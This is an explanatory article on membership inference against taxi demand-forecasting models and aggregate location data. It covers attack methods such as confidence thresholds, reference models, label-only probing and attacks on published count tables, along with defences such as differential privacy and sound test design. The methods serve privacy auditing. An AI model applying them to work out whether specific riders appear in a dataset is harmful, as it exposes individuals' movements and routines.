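# Membership inference on shared mobility forecasting models: how much they reveal about individual users

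## Demand-forecasting models and the membership question

A demand-forecasting model predicts how many trips will start or end in each part of a city, usually over the next hour or half-hour. Taxi firms use these forecasts to send empty cars towards waiting passengers, and city planners use them to see where transport falls short. Developers train the models on records of past trips, which show where particular people went and when.

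Firms often want to share their finished forecasting models. A taxi company may sell forecasts through an online interface, give the model file to a city or university, or build a model jointly with competitors. In all these cases the company keeps its trip records, but the model's parameters are derived from them, and its outputs can carry traces of individual records. A membership inference attack uses such traces to try to determine whether a particular record or person's data was used in training. Data used in training is called a member, and any other data a non-member. Either an attacker or the company's own privacy staff may run this test, the latter to check before release whether the model reveals anything about a particular rider.

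### From a taxi ride to a forecast

In *Privacy-Preserving Taxi-Demand Prediction Using Federated Learning*, Goto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) used six months of data from 16 taxi operators in Japan. One log recorded each car's GPS position about every five seconds, and another recorded each customer's pick-up and drop-off. The researchers joined the two logs by vehicle and time. They located each pick-up from the car's positions in the 45 seconds before and after it, and discarded the event if the GPS had dropped out. The initial 15,178 trips yielded 10,327 events with a known place and time.

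They then divided the map into 1 km squares and the day into one-hour slots, and counted the events in each square and slot. Suppose a woman gets into a taxi outside a station at 18:40 on a Tuesday. If that square's count for 18:00 to 19:00 was six, her pickup raises it to seven. Her drop-off adds one to the count of another square. The counts record nothing else about the ride, including her name, the route or any link between the pickup and the drop-off. In the Japanese data, the counts ranged from 0 to 20.

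To train a model, developers turn the counts into pairs of input and label. A cell-hour record is one such pair. Its input is an area, a time slot and the recent counts, and its label is the next count or the level of that count. Goto and colleagues used only the square and the time as input, with four possible labels (none, low, medium, high). *Privacy-Preserved Taxi Demand Prediction System Utilizing Distributed Data* (Ozeki, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system that two of the same researchers helped to build on data from five operators. It uses hexagons instead of squares, takes the history of demand as input and predicts one of three levels.

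When a model takes past counts as input, a single ride affects several records. Suppose the model predicts each hour's count from the previous six, with one record for each hour. The count for Tuesday 18:00 is then the label of one record and part of the input of the next six. The woman's pick-up therefore affects seven records, and her drop-off affects seven more in the other square.

A user's trips may not change any of the demand labels used to train a forecasting model. If "medium" covers four to eight pick-ups, removing her trip doesn't change the label as long as the count stays in that range. In a quiet suburb at four in the morning, however, a single pick-up can change the label from "none" to "low".

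The model itself is a neural network that computes a score $a_j$ for each demand level $j$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

A model might assign probabilities of 2% to no demand, 10% to low, 71% to medium and 17% to high. Its forecast is then "medium", with a confidence of 0.71. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which for one record is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct level. The loss is 0.34 if that probability is 0.71 and 0.05 if it is 0.95. Other models forecast the number of trips directly, and their loss is the squared difference between the forecast and actual numbers.

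### Who sees what when a model is shared

A query interface gives black-box access, which reveals the least. The customer sends an area and a time and gets back a demand level, perhaps with the probabilities. Publishing the weights (the file of trained parameters) gives white-box access, so anyone with the file can run the model as often as they like and inspect every intermediate step of its calculations.

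Federated learning lets several parties train one model without pooling their data. In the Japanese system, a central server sends the current model to the taxi firms, each firm trains it further on its own trips, and each sends its updated parameters back. The server averages them, giving more weight to firms with more records, and starts the next round. The joint model came within 1% of the accuracy of a model the researchers trained on the firms' pooled data.

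Firms in this arrangement keep their trip records but still share a good deal of information. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a survey by Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes how unequal the participants' access to it is. The server receives each firm's update separately every round, so whoever runs it can try to infer both whether a record was used in training and which firm it came from. A partner firm receives only the averaged model, but if there are just two partners, each can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's. With sixteen, subtraction leaves a blend of the other fifteen firms' contributions. An outsider sees only the finished model unless they intercept the traffic.

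*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) measured how much the attacker's position matters by attacking the same kind of model from all four positions. The model was an image classifier with 100 classes, and guessing at random whether an image was in the training data would have been right half the time.

| Position | What the tester sees | Correct guesses |
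|---|---|---|
| Customer of a query interface | Outputs only | 54.5% |
| Holder of the published weights | Outputs and parameters | 74.3% |
| Partner in federated learning | The averaged model in every round | 72.2% |
| Coordinating server | Each partner's own update in every round | 79.2% |

These figures are for testers who only watch. A server operator who tampers with the training and cuts one participant off from the others reached 87.3%. A taxi forecaster with three or four demand levels is a much smaller model than that classifier, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages from it. The gap between the top row and the others is more useful, because it shows that a model that looked safe to testers using its interface was not safe when they had the file. Theory also supports this. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024)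 showed that the best possible test needs the parameters when developers train by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which overturned earlier claims that outputs were enough.

In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), Melis, Song and colleagues had two or more parties jointly train a model to predict a person's gender from their check-ins on Foursquare, a location-sharing social network. A dishonest partner could tell whether a specific person's location profile was in the other side's data. Its "yes" answers were correct 99% of the time, and it missed no members. The attack depends on the model keeping a separate row of parameters for each possible place, because only the rows for places in the current batch of data change. It gets harder as batches grow. A taxi model with a row for each grid cell would have the same weakness. The rows would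 reveal which cells a rival firm had trained on, which is commercially awkward but falls well short of identifying a passenger.

### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game, so that everyone measures the same thing. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave an early version, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, a close relative:

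1. A challenger draws a training set from some population and trains the target model, the one under test.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads they pick a random record from the training set, and on tails a fresh record from the same population.
3. The tester gets the record, complete with its true label, and access to the model.
4. The tester says "member" or "non-member" and wins if that matches the coin.

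A tester who ignores the model and guesses whether a rider's trips were in the training data is right half the time. Accuracy above that measures what the model reveals about its training data, rather than about general travel patterns. A good model predicts that a station will be busy on Tuesday evenings, and this holds equally for riders whose trips were left out of training. Because members and non-members come from the same population, knowing these patterns doesn't help the tester tell them apart.

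A membership inference test should draw members and non-members from the same distribution, a condition that is easy to break with forecasting models. Developers often train on the earlier months and hold out the latest weeks for evaluation. If a tester takes members from the training months and non-members from the held-out weeks, anyone can tell the two groups apart by date, without using the model.

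Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, adapted the membership inference game to time series forecasting models. They distinguished a record-level test, in which the tester gets one window of data, from a user-level test, in which the tester gets a batch of windows from one person and must say whether any of that person's data went into training.

### Scoring the guesses

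Most tests produce a score for each record and answer "member" when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test flags correctly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags wrongly. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Here are two invented tests, each run on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
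|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 600 | 400 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Test B | 200 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 60% |

Both tests have an AUC of 0.6. The AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half, and 0.5 means guessing. Both tests also have an accuracy of 0.6 and what Yeom and colleagues call an advantage (TPR minus FPR) of 20 points. But two in five of the people Test A flags are non-members, while Test B flags only members, which makes it much worse for riders.

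Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) started this line of work with *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Genetics researchers had already shown that published statistics about a pool of DNA could reveal whether a particular person's genome was in it. Shokri and colleagues tested whether machine learning models similarly reveal whose data they were trained on, including models trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services that the team could only query. They trained imitations of the target model, now usually called reference or shadow models, on data they controlled, and used these to learn how outputs on members of the training data differ from outputs on non-members.

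One of the datasets held Foursquare check-ins from Bangkok between April 2012 and September 2013, reduced to 5,010 user profiles. Each profile was a list of 446 yes-or-no entries recording which half-kilometre squares and which types of venue the person had visited, and the target model sorted people into 30 types. The attack was tested on equal numbers of members, whose profiles were in the training data, and non-members. It caught 98% of the members, and 67.8% of the profiles it flagged belonged to members. Those two figures imply that it also flagged about 47% of the non-members (its false positive rate).

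Each record in that experiment was also one person's profile, so a correct answer was about a specific individual. The data contained no demand counts. People sometimes cite the result as evidence about location models in general, but it doesn't support a claim that broad.

### Why the test can work, even on a well-behaved model

Training directly lowers the loss on records in the training set and only indirectly lowers it on others. The simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues analysed, therefore computes the loss on a record and classifies the record as a member if the loss is low. A number used this way, whether an error or a confidence, is called a signal. For example, if a forecaster put 95% on "low" for a suburban square at four in the morning, when that square is almost always empty, a tester would suspect that the record was in the training set.

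The effect is strongest when a model overfits, meaning it does much better on its training data than on new data. The Bangkok model was right on 100% of its training profiles and about two thirds of the others. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible. They also proved that it isn't necessary, using a somewhat artificial example in which a malicious training algorithm hides membership information in a model that otherwise generalises well.

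Shokri and colleagues found that a model trained with Amazon's service leaked less about membership than one trained with Google's on the same shopping data, although the Amazon model was more overfitted. Carlini and colleagues trained many image classifiers and found that some with the same gap between training and test accuracy differed a hundredfold in how many training examples an attack could identify at a very low false-positive rate.

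A small gap between training and test accuracy doesn't rule out membership inference, because the gap is an average. A model can memorise a handful of training records, retaining details beyond the general pattern, without noticeably changing that average. Suppose a model trained on 10,000 cell-hour records gets 20 unusual ones right only because it memorised them. Its training accuracy rises by just 0.2 percentage points, but those 20 records could still be easy to identify as training data. Carlini and colleagues found that the exposed examples are the unusual ones, which in taxi data would presumably mean an isolated pick-up in a normally empty place at a quiet hour.

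Two features of demand models tend to make membership inference harder. The first is that they have few possible outputs. Shokri and colleagues found that their attack weakened as the number of output classes fell. On the shopping data, 93.5% of the records it flagged were members when the model had 100 classes, 55% with ten and 50.5% with two. The models with fewer classes were also less overfitted, so the two causes are hard to separate. The second feature is that demand counts add riders together. A next-location model does not, because it predicts where one person will go next from that person's earlier places. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) point out in *Secrets Everywhere* that the routines such a model must learn to predict well are the ones its users would want to keep private.

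### The move to low false positive rates

Carlini and colleagues argued against judging membership inference attacks by their average accuracy, using an image classifier that was 92% accurate on new pictures. A simple attack based on the model's loss guessed membership correctly 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most reliable, only 48% were members. Its 60% accuracy came from pictures with a very high loss, which were reliably non-members. When the researchers allowed one false alarm per thousand non-members, the attack found no members. Their own attack, which uses reference models to estimate how hard each record is to classify, found 8.4% of members at the same rate.

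"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" argues that testers should report the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed, very low false positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1%. An attack that identifies a few people for certain has violated their privacy, even if it is useless on everybody else. This measure is hard to use with small taxi datasets. With 500 non-member records, a single false positive gives an FPR of 0.2%, so testers can't measure the TPR at 0.1%.

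The field has largely adopted the low-FPR measure. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) describes a consensus around it, and *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) treats the Carlini attack as the main benchmark for new methods. Jebreel and colleagues think that even these tests overstate the danger, because in practice non-members vastly outnumber members.

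Ozeki and colleagues, who ran a membership test against their own forecaster, worry that an attacker who knows a person's rides were in the training data could identify them as a regular taxi user at particular places and times, and from there guess at a home, a job or a health problem. But a membership test on a demand model checks a record for one map square and one hour. For example, a positive result could show that the firm trained on the record for the station square on Tuesday at 18:00, with its seven events. Whether this reveals anything about a passenger who got in at 18:40 depends on whether the tester can link her to that record, and whether the record would have been different without her.

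## Deciding whose membership to test: a grid-cell record, a trip or a person

Whether something was in a forecaster's training data depends on whether it is a grid-cell record, a trip or a person. Suppose a woman gets into a taxi at 18:40, just as the car's GPS drops out. The firm discards her pick-up, as Goto and colleagues did with such events, but counts the other passengers in that grid square. The training data then includes the record for that square and hour, but not her trip. It still includes her if the firm counted any of her other trips.

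Which unit matters depends on who is asking. A developer checking for memorisation wants to know about grid-cell records, as does a firm that wants to hide from rivals which cells it serves. A suspicious partner who saw a rider get into a cab outside a clinic might ask about that trip, while a stalker might ask whether the rider is a customer. Most riders would worry about being identified as customers, but this is the hardest to test on a demand model because its records describe grid cells, not people.

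### One commuter and 218,400 records

Suppose a city is divided into 100 squares and a taxi firm trains a model on 91 days of hourly counts, or 100 × 24 × 91 = 218,400 cell-hour records. A rider who takes a taxi to work and back every weekday makes 130 trips in those 13 weeks. Her pick-ups affect at most 130 records, about 0.06% of the total, and each of those counts would be one lower without her. If the model takes the previous six counts as input, her pick-ups affect up to 910 records, or about 0.4%.

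She leaves home by taxi at seven in the morning, from a suburban square where nobody else takes one at that hour. Her trip raises the count there from zero to one, which changes the label from "none" to "low". In the evening she gets in downtown, in a square with 20 pick-ups between six and seven, including hers. If "high" starts at nine pick-ups, the label is "high" with or without her. Her 65 evening trips make no difference to a model whose only inputs are the square and the time, because its training file would be identical without them. A model that forecasts exact numbers gets a slightly different file, but a count of 20 typically varies by four or five from one day to the next anyway.

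So she changes 65 labels out of 218,400, or 0.03%, which has a negligible effect on city-wide accuracy. But those 65 are all the weekday records for her home square at seven o'clock. A model trained on her trips will probably forecast "low" there on weekday mornings, and one trained without them will forecast "none". A "low" forecast doesn't identify her, and a neighbour with the same habits would produce the same one. A tester who already knows where she lives and when she leaves could still use it as evidence that this firm drives her.

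A record-level test can miss this completely. Suppose the developers hold out a random fifth of the records. On average, 104 of her pick-ups land in training records and 26 in held-out ones. The held-out records count as non-members, even though the model has trained on dozens of her other mornings in the same square. Comparing the two sets can show whether the model memorised particular hours, but not what it learned from her, because her pick-ups are in both.

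The data also include drivers. A driver who picks up 20 passengers a day on 65 days adds 1,300 to the counts, ten times as much as the commuter, so a firm that tests only riders' membership may overlook the people most exposed.

### Whether one person shows in a table of counts

Developers train demand models on counts, so it is useful to know whether an attacker can detect a person in the counts alone. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017) frames this as a membership game without a demand model. The attacker names a target. A challenger picks a group of other people at random and tosses a coin to decide whether the target or somebody else takes the last place. The challenger then totals the group's movements by place and hour and gives the totals to the attacker, who guesses whether they include the target.

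They ran it on two datasets. One covered four weeks of London travel in March 2010, from the 10,000 most used Oyster cards (prepaid travel cards) at 582 stations. The other followed 534 San Francisco cabs for three weeks across a grid of 100 squares. Each "person" in the second dataset is a cab, so its results apply more to drivers than to passengers.

For each of 150 targets per dataset, the attacker built hundreds of practice tables, half with the target and half without. The attacker then trained a classifier to tell them apart from seven summary statistics per place, such as the mean and variance of its hourly counts. How well this worked depended heavily on what the attacker knew beforehand and on how many people the table covered. These are the mean AUCs for London with one week of hourly counts:

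| People in the table | Attacker knows where 1,100 riders, including the target, were that week | Attacker knows earlier tables for other groups and whether the target was in each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | above 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | a little above 0.5 | about 0.5 |

This evidence suggests that most people's membership is hard to detect in a group of a thousand. Cabs were harder to detect than commuters because they go where their passengers send them and don't repeat the previous week's pattern. Even when the attacker had earlier tables for other groups and each group had only five cabs, the mean AUC was only 0.71.

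A third kind of attacker did far better, having seen earlier weeks of counts for the same groups it attacked and knowing which of them included the target. In London its AUC was 0.99 even for tables covering 9,500 people. With groups of 1,000, the AUC was 0.97 for counts from a single Monday and 0.80 for a Saturday. These fell to 0.91 and 0.72 when the counts covered only eight hours of the day. Pyrgelis and colleagues attributed the higher weekday AUC to commuters' regular habits.

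Regularity surely matters, but the 0.99 should be interpreted with caution. The attacker trained on three weeks of counts for 150 groups and was tested on the same groups in the fourth week. A classifier can do well on that test by matching a group's overall pattern to what it learned about whether the target belonged to that group, without being able to spot one rider among 9,500. Guan, Guépin and colleagues (2024), in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, add that hardly anyone would know the target's status in hundreds of past tables unless they had built the tables themselves.

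The London targets were also very heavy travellers. Each card appeared in the data 728 times in four weeks on average. The commuter would appear 80 times, counting both pick-ups and drop-offs.

### Who stands out

In *Measuring Membership Privacy on Aggregate Location Time-Series* (2019), Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro reanalysed their earlier data to find out whose membership the attack detects. In London the best predictor was how many different stations a person used. The next was how often their movements were unique, meaning that nobody else made the same sequence of stops in that hour. This happened in about 14 of the week's 168 hours for the tenth of targets who were easiest to detect, and in about four for the hardest tenth. People who travelled between popular stations at rush hour were harder to detect, while trips to rarely visited places at unusual times made people easier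 to detect. This suggests that the taxi commuter's records in her quiet home square would expose her more than those in the busy evening square.

Merging all of downtown San Francisco into one square removed only a quarter of the attack's edge over guessing, because a cab's working hours were enough to detect it. The experiment assumed that the attacker knew the movements of half the cabs, which is generous. Merging the hours into a single week as well removed 96% of the edge but made the table useless.

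### An attack that needs only the table and the target

These attackers needed either other people's movements or many labelled tables, and an outsider is unlikely to have either. Guan and colleagues' attacker needs only the published table and some knowledge of where and when the target travelled, and makes up everyone else's movements.

1. From the table, the attacker estimates how popular each place is, how busy each hour is, and how many visits the average person makes.
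2. The attacker invents 5,000 people who fit those estimates, each moving around a small cluster of neighbouring places.
3. The attacker adds up random groups of invented people into practice tables, and puts the real target's movements into half of them.
4. A classifier learns to tell the two kinds of table apart, and the attacker applies it to the published one.

The tests used call records from about 11,000 phone users in a Latin American city, covering June 2021 and roughly 500 antenna areas, and a week of location-tagged tweets from 4,840 people in Milan. With 1,000 people in the table, the mean AUC was at least 0.99 on both datasets. With 3,000 phone users, it was still 0.98.

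Part of that success comes from a simple rule. If the target was somewhere at an hour for which the table shows zero people, the target can't be in the table. For the taxi commuter, a single zero for her home square at seven on a day she travelled would show that she isn't in it. The rule needs exact counts, and it stops working when the publisher replaces every count of one with a zero. Without the rule, the classifier still reached an AUC of 0.98 on the phone data and 0.92 on the tweets.

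The tables were also mostly empty, and 99% of the nonzero phone counts were five or less. A table of 500 areas and 720 hours has 360,000 cells, so an aggregate over 1,000 people can still have only a few people, or none, in most cells. Taxi counts in quiet grid squares are similarly low.

With only a random tenth of the target's visits, the attacker reached an AUC of 0.84 on the phone data, even after the publisher had added some noise and removed counts of one. But the attacker needed to know when the visits happened. When the attacker knew every place the target had visited but none of the hours, the AUC was below 0.6. So someone who knows only that the commuter lives in one square and works in another wouldn't get far with this method, but a colleague who sees her arrive each morning might.

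Both teams mostly report AUC, which is a poor measure of how many people an attacker could identify with near certainty. Guan and colleagues tested each target on 100 tables, half of them without the target, so the lowest nonzero false positive rate they could measure for each target was 2%.

### Noise, and what it protects

Publishers can add random noise to every count in a table. They usually set the amount by differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change the published result. A smaller value of the limit's parameter, epsilon, means a tighter limit and more noise. Much like a tester, the publisher has to choose whether the unit is a single visit, everything one person did in a day, or everything that person did over the whole period.

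The choice of unit can matter more than epsilon. When Guan and colleagues added noise that protected single visits at an epsilon of 1, their attack still had an AUC above 0.97 on the phone data. At the same epsilon, noise that protected a person's whole day reduced the AUC to below 0.55.

Hiding more of a person's records makes the counts less accurate. In the 2017 London experiments, the busiest card appeared 207 times in a week, so hiding a cardholder's entire week took 207 times as much noise as hiding one visit. At an epsilon of 1, the average error was 82 times the count when hiding the week and 0.3 times the count when hiding one visit. Methods that use the regular pattern of hourly data were much more accurate, and one had an average error of only 3% at an epsilon of 10. That method removed 45% of the attack's advantage when the attacker had trained on clean tables, but only 20% when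 the attacker had trained on tables with the same kind of noise. Both reductions were measured in a worst case, where the attacker already knew the exact counts and would have been right every time without noise.

### From the counts to the model

A demand model that developers train only on counts can't tell an attacker more about a rider than the counts themselves would. Write $C$ for the table of training counts and $r$ for the random numbers that training uses, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The trained model is then

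$$M = t(C, r)$$

where $t$ is the training procedure. Now suppose someone has a test that examines $M$ and flags members with a certain true positive rate and false positive rate. A person who holds $C$ can draw new random numbers, run $t$, and apply the same test to the result. Their two rates will be the same. So the best possible test on the counts is at least as good as the best possible test on the model, at every false positive rate $\alpha$:

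$$\mathrm{TPR}^{*}_{M}(\alpha) \le \mathrm{TPR}^{*}_{C}(\alpha)$$

Here $\mathrm{TPR}^{*}$ is the highest true positive rate that any test can reach. This result is a data-processing inequality. It covers both black-box and white-box access, since the parameters and the outputs both come from $M$.

The inequality's upper limit on what a model can reveal can be very high. In the phone data, the counts revealed people's membership almost perfectly, so a model trained on them could in principle do the same. A forecaster probably retains much less, because it is meant to smooth out the details that distinguish individuals, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this.

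Riders are better protected when the counts themselves hide them. For the model whose inputs are only the square and the time and whose labels are demand levels, $C$ can be the table of levels instead of the table of counts. A rider who never changes a level leaves this table exactly as it would have been without her, so no test on the model can do better than guessing whether she is in it. The commuter's evening trips don't change any level, but her morning trips do.

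When firms train a model jointly, the argument applies to each firm's own table. If 16 operators share 20 evening pick-ups, most of them have only one or two, and a rider hidden in the combined count may be the only passenger in her own firm's count. The firms exchange parameters computed from these smaller counts, so the ceiling on leakage is higher than an estimate from the pooled data.

The argument also fails when developers give the model any data about riders besides the counts, such as the personal histories and user IDs that a next-location model may learn from. It can fail even for a demand model if developers add, for example, the number of trips between each pair of squares. The argument then applies only to the table that includes those trip numbers, where a rider is easier to find.

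Some time-series forecasters are trained on individual series instead of totals. Johansson and colleagues tested models trained on brain recordings and household electricity use, where each series belongs to one patient or one household. Their user-level tests often identified members perfectly. Those results don't carry over to a model of total pick-ups per square, except perhaps in squares with a single regular customer.

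### Why a failed attack proves little

If a firm's attack on its own model fails, the firm learns only that this attack fails. The work on location counts shows how much attack results can vary on the same data.

In 2017 the London attack did barely better than guessing on groups of 1,000 when the attacker knew a subset of riders' movements. Two years later the same team used the same riders and counts but replaced its summary statistics with principal component analysis, which condenses many correlated numbers into a few. The mean AUC in that setting rose by 65%, which puts it above 0.8, since the earlier score was above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

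Guan and colleagues similarly got a stronger attack by changing how they built the practice tables. Earlier attackers drew a new random group of people for every table. Guan and colleagues drew the groups in pairs that were identical except that one included the target and the other a stand-in, so that the classifier could learn the difference the target makes. On the Milan tweets, with noise protecting each person's day at an epsilon of 4, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.83. A publisher who had run only the older attack would have concluded that the noise worked.

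Liu, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks*, found the same problem by comparing attacks with theory. Differential privacy lets researchers calculate how accurate the best possible attack on a noisy table could be. The usual neural-network attack was much less accurate than that, even when the attacker knew every other person's movements. The network had learned to add up the target's counts and compare the total with a threshold. That rule is best for Gaussian noise, but for Laplace noise it is better to score each count separately and then add up the scores. The network could learn the better rule, but only with much more training data than earlier studies had used.

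The measured success of an attack is therefore a lower bound on the true risk. To set an upper bound, a firm needs an argument that covers every attack, such as the one about unchanged levels or a differential privacy guarantee for a suitable unit.

### Building the comparison group

Testers can choose members and non-members badly in two ways, and the errors point in opposite directions.

If members and non-members share people or data, the test makes the model look safer than it is. Johansson and colleagues cut each person's series into windows of 120 steps, 100 as input and 20 to forecast, moving forward one step at a time. Neighbouring windows therefore share 119 of their 120 values, and each person contributes 14,881 windows. A random split of windows would fill the non-member group with near-copies of members, so even a model that had memorised everything would perform similarly on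 both groups. To avoid this, they split the data by person. In each run they used 20 people for training, 20 as non-members, 20 for deciding when to stop training, and 40 for the attacker's reference models.

Demand records are harder because riders share them, so the firm has to split the riders before it counts their trips. It might leave out all trips by a random 5% of its customers and train on the rest. With 20,000 customers, this gives 1,000 non-members, just enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, and lowers the counts by only about 5%. Leaving out half the customers would give more non-members but much lower counts, in which the remaining riders would stand out more than they will in the released model.

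To test one rider's membership, the firm can train many models, half with her trips and half with another customer's trips in their place. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of language models, notes that attacks with a reference model get stronger as that model gets closer to "the same model, trained without" the item being tested. Language-model developers can rarely afford that many training runs, but a taxi forecaster is small enough that a firm often can.

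Testing a person's membership requires a way to link trips to customers. The firm may have no way to do this for rides hailed in the street. It can then test only single trips, which will understate the exposure of regular riders.

In a record-level test, if the model takes the past six hourly counts as input, the held-out count for 18:00 is also an input to the training records for the next six hours. The tester should therefore hold out whole days for randomly chosen squares, and drop the six hours on either side of each day from both the training and held-out groups.

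The opposite error is to take members and non-members from different dates or districts, as testers do when they reuse the weeks held out for checking accuracy. Travel habits, school schedules and weather change, so a model does worse on later weeks whether or not it has memorised anything. A firm that wants to test both accuracy and membership needs to hold out later weeks for the first and randomly chosen riders from the training weeks for the second.

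Differences between districts can push the result either way, regardless of whether the model has memorised anything. Suppose the members come from the city centre and the non-members from the suburbs. In an empty suburb at night, the model correctly predicts "none" with 98% probability, which gives a loss of 0.02. In the centre it gives the correct level a probability of 60%, for a loss of 0.51. An attack that treats low loss as a sign of membership will flag the suburbs and score far below 0.5, which makes the model look safe. If the firm had trained on the suburbs and held out the centre, the same attack would look highly effective.

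### The same mistake in language models

Researchers testing language models made the mistake, on a large scale, of comparing members and non-members from different periods. Few developers publish their training data, so testers treated text from before a model's release as members and newer text as non-members. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) checked the resulting datasets in *SoK*, a review presented at a security conference in 2025, using a classifier that only counted words and never used the language model. On WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia passages, it separated the presumed members from the presumed non-members with an AUC of 0.99. The words that best distinguished the two groups were years, such as 2014 and 2023.

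They found such differences in every dataset of this kind they could obtain, and at least ten new attack methods had relied on such data. On a random split of one model's actual training data, the attacks did barely better than guessing.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, reached the same conclusion on eight datasets. On WikiMIA, the best published attack caught 43.2% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. Checking whether a passage mentioned any date from 2023 or later caught 52.3%, and a word-counting classifier caught 94.7%. Even for scientific papers from two consecutive months, looking for a few fashionable words slightly beat the best attack, catching 2.7% of members against 2.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. A demand forecaster with members from March and non-members from April has the same problem, because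 Easter's effect on demand can separate the two groups.

The practice has continued despite the warnings. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a 2025 update of WikiMIA that kept the members from before 2017 and moved the non-members to after March 2024, which widened the gap to seven years. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a cleaner method for models whose developers publish the training data and copies of the model saved partway through training. The members are text the model had processed by a given point, and the non-members are text it had not yet reached. Both come from the same data, so dates can't separate them. The method suits language models, which often go through their data about once, but not a taxi forecaster that goes through all its records dozens of times, because every record is a member after the first round.

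Cleaning up a bad split afterwards can make it worse. Meeus and colleagues examined a dataset whose makers had split it at random and then removed non-members that overlapped too much with the training text. The strictest version of this filter raised the word-counting classifier's AUC on biomedical papers from 0.48 to 0.78, because the remaining non-members were unusual texts. A taxi firm that deleted every held-out record resembling a training record would likewise be left with records of unusual events, such as strikes, storms and stadium concerts.

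Their word-counting check is easy to adapt to demand data. Before testing the forecaster, the tester trains a simple classifier to separate members from non-members using each record's square, hour, date and counts. If the classifier scores well above 0.5, the split is flawed and any attack result will be inflated. A score near 0.5 is a good sign but doesn't prove the split is sound, since a better classifier might still find a difference.

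## A first test: querying a taxi-demand model for its confidence

Once a tester has matched groups of member and non-member records, the simplest test uses only the model's outputs. A model that forecasts low, medium or high demand usually returns a probability for each level. An unusually confident forecast is weak evidence that the record was in the training data.

### Running the test

1. The tester collects candidate records, each with the inputs the model needs, such as an area, an hour and the recent counts.
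2. The tester queries the model with each record and notes the three probabilities.
3. The tester keeps the largest, called the top probability, which lies between 1/3 and 1.
4. If the top probability exceeds a threshold, the tester answers "member".
5. Someone who has the list of training records counts the members flagged (hits) and the non-members flagged (false alarms).

Here is the test on six invented records, with a threshold of 0.85:

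| Area and hour | Low / mid / high | Actual level | In training data? | Test's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, Tuesday 18:00 | 0.02 / 0.91 / 0.07 | mid | yes | member |
| Hospital, Wednesday 10:00 | 0.05 / 0.07 / 0.88 | high | yes | member |
| Harbour, Saturday 02:00 | 0.62 / 0.30 / 0.08 | low | yes | non-member |
| Suburb, Monday 04:00 | 0.98 / 0.02 / 0.00 | low | no | member |
| Stadium, Sunday 21:00 | 0.87 / 0.10 / 0.03 | high | no | member |
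| Market, Friday 12:00 | 0.20 / 0.55 / 0.25 | mid | no | non-member |

The test flags two of the three members and two of the three non-members, so it does no better than random guessing. It flags the suburb because demand there at four in the morning, when the area is empty, is easy to forecast whether or not the record was in the training data. It flags the stadium because the model gives a wrong forecast with high confidence on a concert night.

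A tester who knows the actual level can avoid the stadium error by using the model's probability for that level instead of its top probability. For the stadium this is 0.03, a loss of 3.5, which strongly suggests a non-member. The suburb is still a false alarm, which a tester can fix only by estimating how hard each record is to forecast.

The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) lists two other common signals, entropy and correctness. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, and with only three levels it adds little information beyond the top probability. Correctness is cruder because the tester answers "member" whenever the forecast level is right. If a model gets 80% of its training records right and 70% of the others, this rule has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 70%, so it is right 55% of the time.

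A firm can hide the probabilities and return only the level, but this doesn't necessarily stop the attack. Dai and Lu (2025), in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, altered each input slightly many times and counted how often the predicted label stayed the same, since predictions on training data tend to be more stable. Their attack was up to 82.5% accurate on models that classify whole networks, such as molecules. Nobody seems to have tried it on a demand model, but a tester could change the recent counts by one or two and see when "mid" turns into "low".

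### When the model returns a number

If a model forecasts a count instead of a level, the tester answers "member" when the error $|y-\hat y|$ between the actual count $y$ and the forecast $\hat y$ is below a threshold $\tau$. For example, if the model forecasts 6.8 events at the station and the record has 7, the error is 0.2.

Forecast errors grow with demand, so a threshold on the raw error mostly separates quiet areas from busy ones. A forecast of 0.1 for a suburb with no pick-ups has an error of 0.1, while a good forecast for a downtown square with 20 pick-ups may be off by four. Dividing each error by the square root of the forecast makes them roughly comparable, because random counts vary by about the square root of their average.

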